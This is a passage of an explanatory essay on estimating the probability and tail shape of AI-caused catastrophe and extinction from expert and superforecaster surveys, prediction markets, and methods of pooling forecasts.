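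Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI was roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. These forecasts imply an index of about 2 for nuclear weapons. So they seem to have thought that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and that an AI catastrophe was much more likely to kill everyone.

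A ratio of medians may not be anyone's view, because the two medians can come from different people. Suppose three forecasters give these probabilities:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| B | 2% | 0.02% | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0.5% | 1.3 |

The medians, 2% and 0.5%, imply an index of 0.6, but none of the three forecasters has an index close to that. It is better to calculate each forecaster's index first and then take the median, which here is 1.3.

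*Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a later reading of the Metaculus question about whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would kill at least 95% of humanity. The median answer was 50%, and the middle half of forecasters ranged from 15% to 87.5%. A catastrophe in that series kills at least 10%, so these answers imply a median index of 0.31 and a range from 0.84 down to 0.06. A pure power law with an index of 1.6 would imply an answer of 2.7%. Most of these forecasters therefore expect a very heavy tail, and those at the upper end are close to the all-or-nothing view that Dickens defended.

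### The 2026 panel and smaller disasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer forecasts from its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Experts gave a median probability of 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

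The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
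|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A 62% chance of at least one event allows for several, so the two severities should be compared by expected numbers of events. By the formula from the first section, 62% corresponds to 0.97 expected events by 2050, and the chances of the larger catastrophe correspond to about 0.01 if progress is slow and 0.05 if it is rapid. One in 96 of the smaller events would therefore kill a tenth of humanity in the slow case, and one in 19 in the rapid case. The implied index between 50 deaths and 800 million is 0.28 for slow progress and 0.18 for rapid. Under the lognormal in the running example, the chance that an attack kills more than 800 million people is only one in 36,000.

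The comparison is rough because the 62% isn't conditional on either scenario and because the smaller event can qualify through financial damage alone. If the analyst could exclude events that kill fewer than 50 people, the index would be even lower.

An average over seven powers of ten can also hide the shape of the curve. Most of these smaller events might be accidents that never kill more than a few thousand people, while a separate kind of event accounts for nearly all the chance of a global catastrophe. The panel's reasons partly support this, because errors in infrastructure are not an obvious route to 800 million deaths. Other panellists said that smaller disasters would act as warnings and lead governments to impose protections before a global catastrophe could happen, which would thin the tail.

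The institute avoided the problem with ratios of medians in one calculation by dividing each respondent's probability of an AI catastrophe by that person's probability of a catastrophe from any cause, and then taking the median. The median share of this century's risk attributed to AI was about 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. The panel's published highlights don't include extinction, so they can't replace the 2022 figures for the last tenfold step.

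### A survey of 272 experts on 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked about severity more directly in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so 34 to 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

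For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it could cause over the next five years. "Substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm meant anything above that up to a million deaths, or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or a comparable harm such as the global collapse of democracy.

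Without new measures by governments and companies, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective measures, both fell to about 12%, and no risk fell below 5%. The confidence interval reflects uncertainty about the experts' average, not about how likely the harm is.

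Combining these probabilities requires knowing how correlated the risks are. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the same few disasters account for most of the risks, the combined chance could be close to the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be correlated but didn't ask for a combined probability.

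The 21.5% is far higher than the forecasts in the 2022 tournament, where the median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.01% among superforecasters and 0.35% among experts. Some of the gap may come from the different thresholds, which Saeri and colleagues point out are a million deaths for their estimate and 800 million for the tournament's. A power law with an index of 0.63 would give both their 21.5% at a million deaths and the tournament experts' 0.35% at 800 million. Matching the superforecasters' 0.01% instead would require an index of 1.17. Saeri and colleagues also report averages, while the tournament reports medians, and a few very worried experts can raise an average without changing the median.

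The financial thresholds make such comparisons even less certain. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues pairs a loss of $100 billion with a million deaths, whereas the 2026 panel pairs the same loss with 50 deaths. A question on Manifold, a mostly play-money prediction market, counts each death as $10 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to 10,000 deaths. If the experts in the Delphi study were mostly thinking of financial losses, their threshold was closer to 10,000 deaths than to a million, and the index implied by their forecast and that of the tournament's experts falls from 0.63 to 0.38.

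The study also doesn't subdivide its top level, which includes both a loss of $100 billion and human extinction. An analyst can therefore use it to estimate how much probability to put in the tail, but not to choose a curve there. Even that estimate is uncertain, because Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic harm, and they warn that AI risk specialists may be less well calibrated than experienced forecasters.

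### Extrapolating from small disasters

Grilo's fit to Metaculus forecasts of small AI catastrophes gave a 0.004% chance of extinction from an AI malfunction before 2100, but it extrapolates over a very wide range. Two questions in *Probability of AI-caused disaster* show how sensitive such a calculation is. Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in damage before 2032, and a 25% chance that one would kill at least 1,000 people or cause $200 billion in damage.

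These probabilities correspond to 1.61 and 0.29 expected events. The second death threshold is ten times the first, which gives an index of 0.75, but the second financial threshold is 200 times the first, which gives an index of 0.32. If the forecasts cover about seven years and the rate then stays the same until 2100, extending the curve from 1,000 deaths to 8 billion gives a 0.002% chance of extinction with the first index, close to Grilo's answer, and 1.8% with the second. The forecasts alone don't show which index is right, because forecasters gave one probability covering both kinds of harm.

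The questions also exclude deliberate misuse by people and require an AI system to behave unexpectedly, so they leave out many of the attacks in the running example.

*The curve of AI death*, another LessWrong post, argues for starting with a power law because plagues, wars and financial disasters seem to follow one. It describes the alternative as an almost binary curve, in which a few people die in car accidents and then, within a few years, everyone dies at once. The post says that people who expect this don't have enough evidence to move so far from the power law.

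To test the idea, the post's author opened Manifold markets on several death tolls, hoping that their prices would trace a curve. A market on extinction is a poor guide because nobody who correctly bets that it will happen can collect. Winners can collect at smaller tolls, but a power law and an all-or-nothing curve are hardest to tell apart there, since both allow for some small disasters.

So far, thin trading makes such prices unreliable. In one series of Manifold markets on disasters before 2029, prices implied a 56% chance of at least 10,000 deaths but only a 55% chance of at least 1,000, although the second can't be less likely than the first. Most of these markets had fewer than 15 traders. Two similar markets on AI wiping out humanity before 2030 stood at 13% and 5%.

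### Narrow intervals and tiny odds

Forecasts can also be wrong because of how people answer, for example if they are overconfident. The table shows how the running example changes if the expert's 90% interval actually contains fewer than 90% of events and the median stays at 10,000. The power law replaces the lognormal above a million deaths and has an index of 1.

| Events inside the interval | σ | More than 8 billion deaths, lognormal | More than 8 billion deaths, power law |
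|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.80 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 160,000 |
| 80% | 3.59 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 70% | 4.44 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 53,000 |
| 60% | 5.47 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 40,000 |

Correcting for overconfidence can matter more than choosing between a lognormal and a power law. If the interval contains only 60% of events, the lognormal's probability rises by a factor of about 11,000 and the power law's by a factor of four, which makes the lognormal's probability far higher than the power law's.

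Relying on one expert can make σ too small even if that expert is well calibrated. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that experts' own uncertainty and disagreement between experts each account for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. If the same were true of forecasts of the logarithm of deaths, including the disagreement would double σ² and raise σ from 2.80 to 3.96. The chance of more than 8 billion deaths would then be about one in 3,300. But the finding covers forecasts of AI progress, and disagreement about death tolls could be larger or smaller.

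The wording of a question can have an even larger effect. In a survey of the public alongside the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when it asked for odds. If a survey asked about catastrophe in percentages and extinction in odds, an effect of that size on the extinction answer would raise the implied tail index by almost 6.

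The version with odds also showed people examples of very low probabilities, so it is unclear whether the odds or the examples changed their answers. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader argued that the examples probably mattered more. Another expected the effect to persist with few examples, because people usually see odds used for tiny chances, as in a lottery. Percentages can also bias answers by leading people to choose numbers between 1 and 99.

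One of the institute's employees thought that the wording affected the tournament's participants less than the public, since most of the experts had already thought carefully about the subject. This is plausible but untested. Participants may also have anchored on the seven earlier estimates in the tournament's background material on AI, four of which were exactly 5%. The experts weren't a random sample of their field either, since 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement.

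### Pooling forecasts

The way an analyst combines forecasts can change both the probability of a catastrophe and the implied tail. Analysts can use the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n probabilities. The choice makes little difference when forecasts are similar. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, pooled estimates of 10%, 10%, 40% and 12% for a third world war into a geometric mean of 15%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 18%.

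The difference grows when forecasts span several orders of magnitude, as they often do for extinction. A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so an analyst would have to drop or change the seven zeros that Grilo found among the tournament's forecasts for AI. The next table pools the forecasts of the three imaginary forecasters from earlier. The last row uses the geometric mean of the odds, p / (1 − p), and converts the result back into a probability.

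| Method | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | 0.5% | 0.60 |
| Arithmetic mean | 4.3% | 0.51% | 0.93 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.8% | 0.22% | 1.11 |

Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 essay, used the geometric mean of odds to argue that the risk from an AI system escaping human control is about 1.6%, much lower than most people in the field believe. Bates started from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which divides the route to catastrophe into six steps, such as whether AI systems seek power and whether they gain enough of it to disempower humanity. Forty-two people from online forums estimated the probability of each step. Bates then:

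1. picked one person's answer for each step at random;
2. multiplied the six answers to get one artificial forecast;
3. repeated this 5,000 times;
4. took the geometric mean of the odds, which gave 1.6%.

About half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%, and around 5% of them were 50% or higher. Low values are common because one low answer makes the product low, and a high answer to another step can't make up for it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% give a product of about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% doesn't raise it.

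The method comes from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans haven't found alien civilisations. The average number of civilisations can be huge even if there is a good chance that there are none, so the average is misleading. The argument doesn't carry over directly to AI, because Bates is already averaging probabilities. The arithmetic mean of the artificial forecasts is 9.65%. Uncertainty about the steps doesn't lower it, because when an analyst picks the answers independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the mean answers, apart from sampling error. The fall to 1.6% comes from using a different average.

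Picking the answer for each step independently can itself make the mean too low. Suppose half the respondents give 90% for each of two steps and the other half give 10% for each. Multiplying randomly paired answers gives a mean of 25%, but multiplying each person's own two answers gives a mean of 41%. Bates accepts that the method is unreliable when the steps are correlated.

### Which average to bet on

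In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, a reader objected that fair betting odds require the arithmetic mean. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two biased coins, one that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chosen coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, which is the arithmetic mean of 99% and 1%. The geometric mean is only about 10% for heads and also about 10% for tails, so the two probabilities don't add up to one.

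Bates replied that the essay had used odds, which give the correct 50% in this example. But that is only because the example is symmetrical. The reader therefore offered another, in which the chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9%, and someone who used it would turn down a good bet. (The reader gives 9.85%, which is the odds converted to a percentage, not the probability.)

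The reader is right to bet on the arithmetic mean when the possibilities are different worlds with known probabilities. Pooling several people's opinions is a different problem, for which the reader accepted that a geometric mean of odds may be reasonable. If one well-informed forecaster says 0.1% and another says 10%, the two figures may be noisy estimates of the same risk, and an analyst need not give each a 50% chance of being correct. The reader suggested pooling the estimates for each step with a geometric mean, describing the remaining uncertainty with distributions, and then betting on the arithmetic mean of the result.

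Bates didn't think either average was clearly right for the survey and cared more about the distribution, which a single average doesn't show. Bates argued that if there is a good chance the risk is very low and a small chance it is very high, funders should spend more on finding out which is true and prepare a separate strategy for each case.

The reader replied that a distribution of probabilities is useful only if the analyst divides up the possible worlds sensibly. A 10% risk could be an equal chance of 9.9% and 10.1%, an equal chance of 1% and 19%, or a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. All three descriptions can fit the same procedure for drawing balls from urns. The choice among them matters for a decision only if the worlds differ in ways that the decision maker can't change. The inherent difficulty of AI alignment might be such a difference, but funders may be able to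 influence whether companies take precautions.

### A lognormal for a probability

The same discussion includes the example of someone who believes the risk is 1%, give or take a factor of 6.5 for one standard deviation. A lognormal with a median of 1% and a σ of ln 6.5, or 1.87, could describe this belief. The reader put the lognormal's arithmetic mean at about 1.4%, but the formula e^(μ + σ²/2) gives 5.8%.

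That is also too high, because a lognormal has no upper limit and a probability can't exceed 1. This one passes 100% at two and a half standard deviations above the median, so it gives a 0.7% chance that the probability of catastrophe exceeds 100%. These impossible values contribute 28% of the mean.

An analyst can avoid this by applying the bell curve to the logarithm of the odds, since odds have no upper limit while the probability stays below 1. Another option is to use the lognormal for the expected number of events, λ, which also has no upper limit, and convert λ into a probability with 1 − e^(−λ). With a median of 1% and the same σ, both methods give a mean probability of about 4%.
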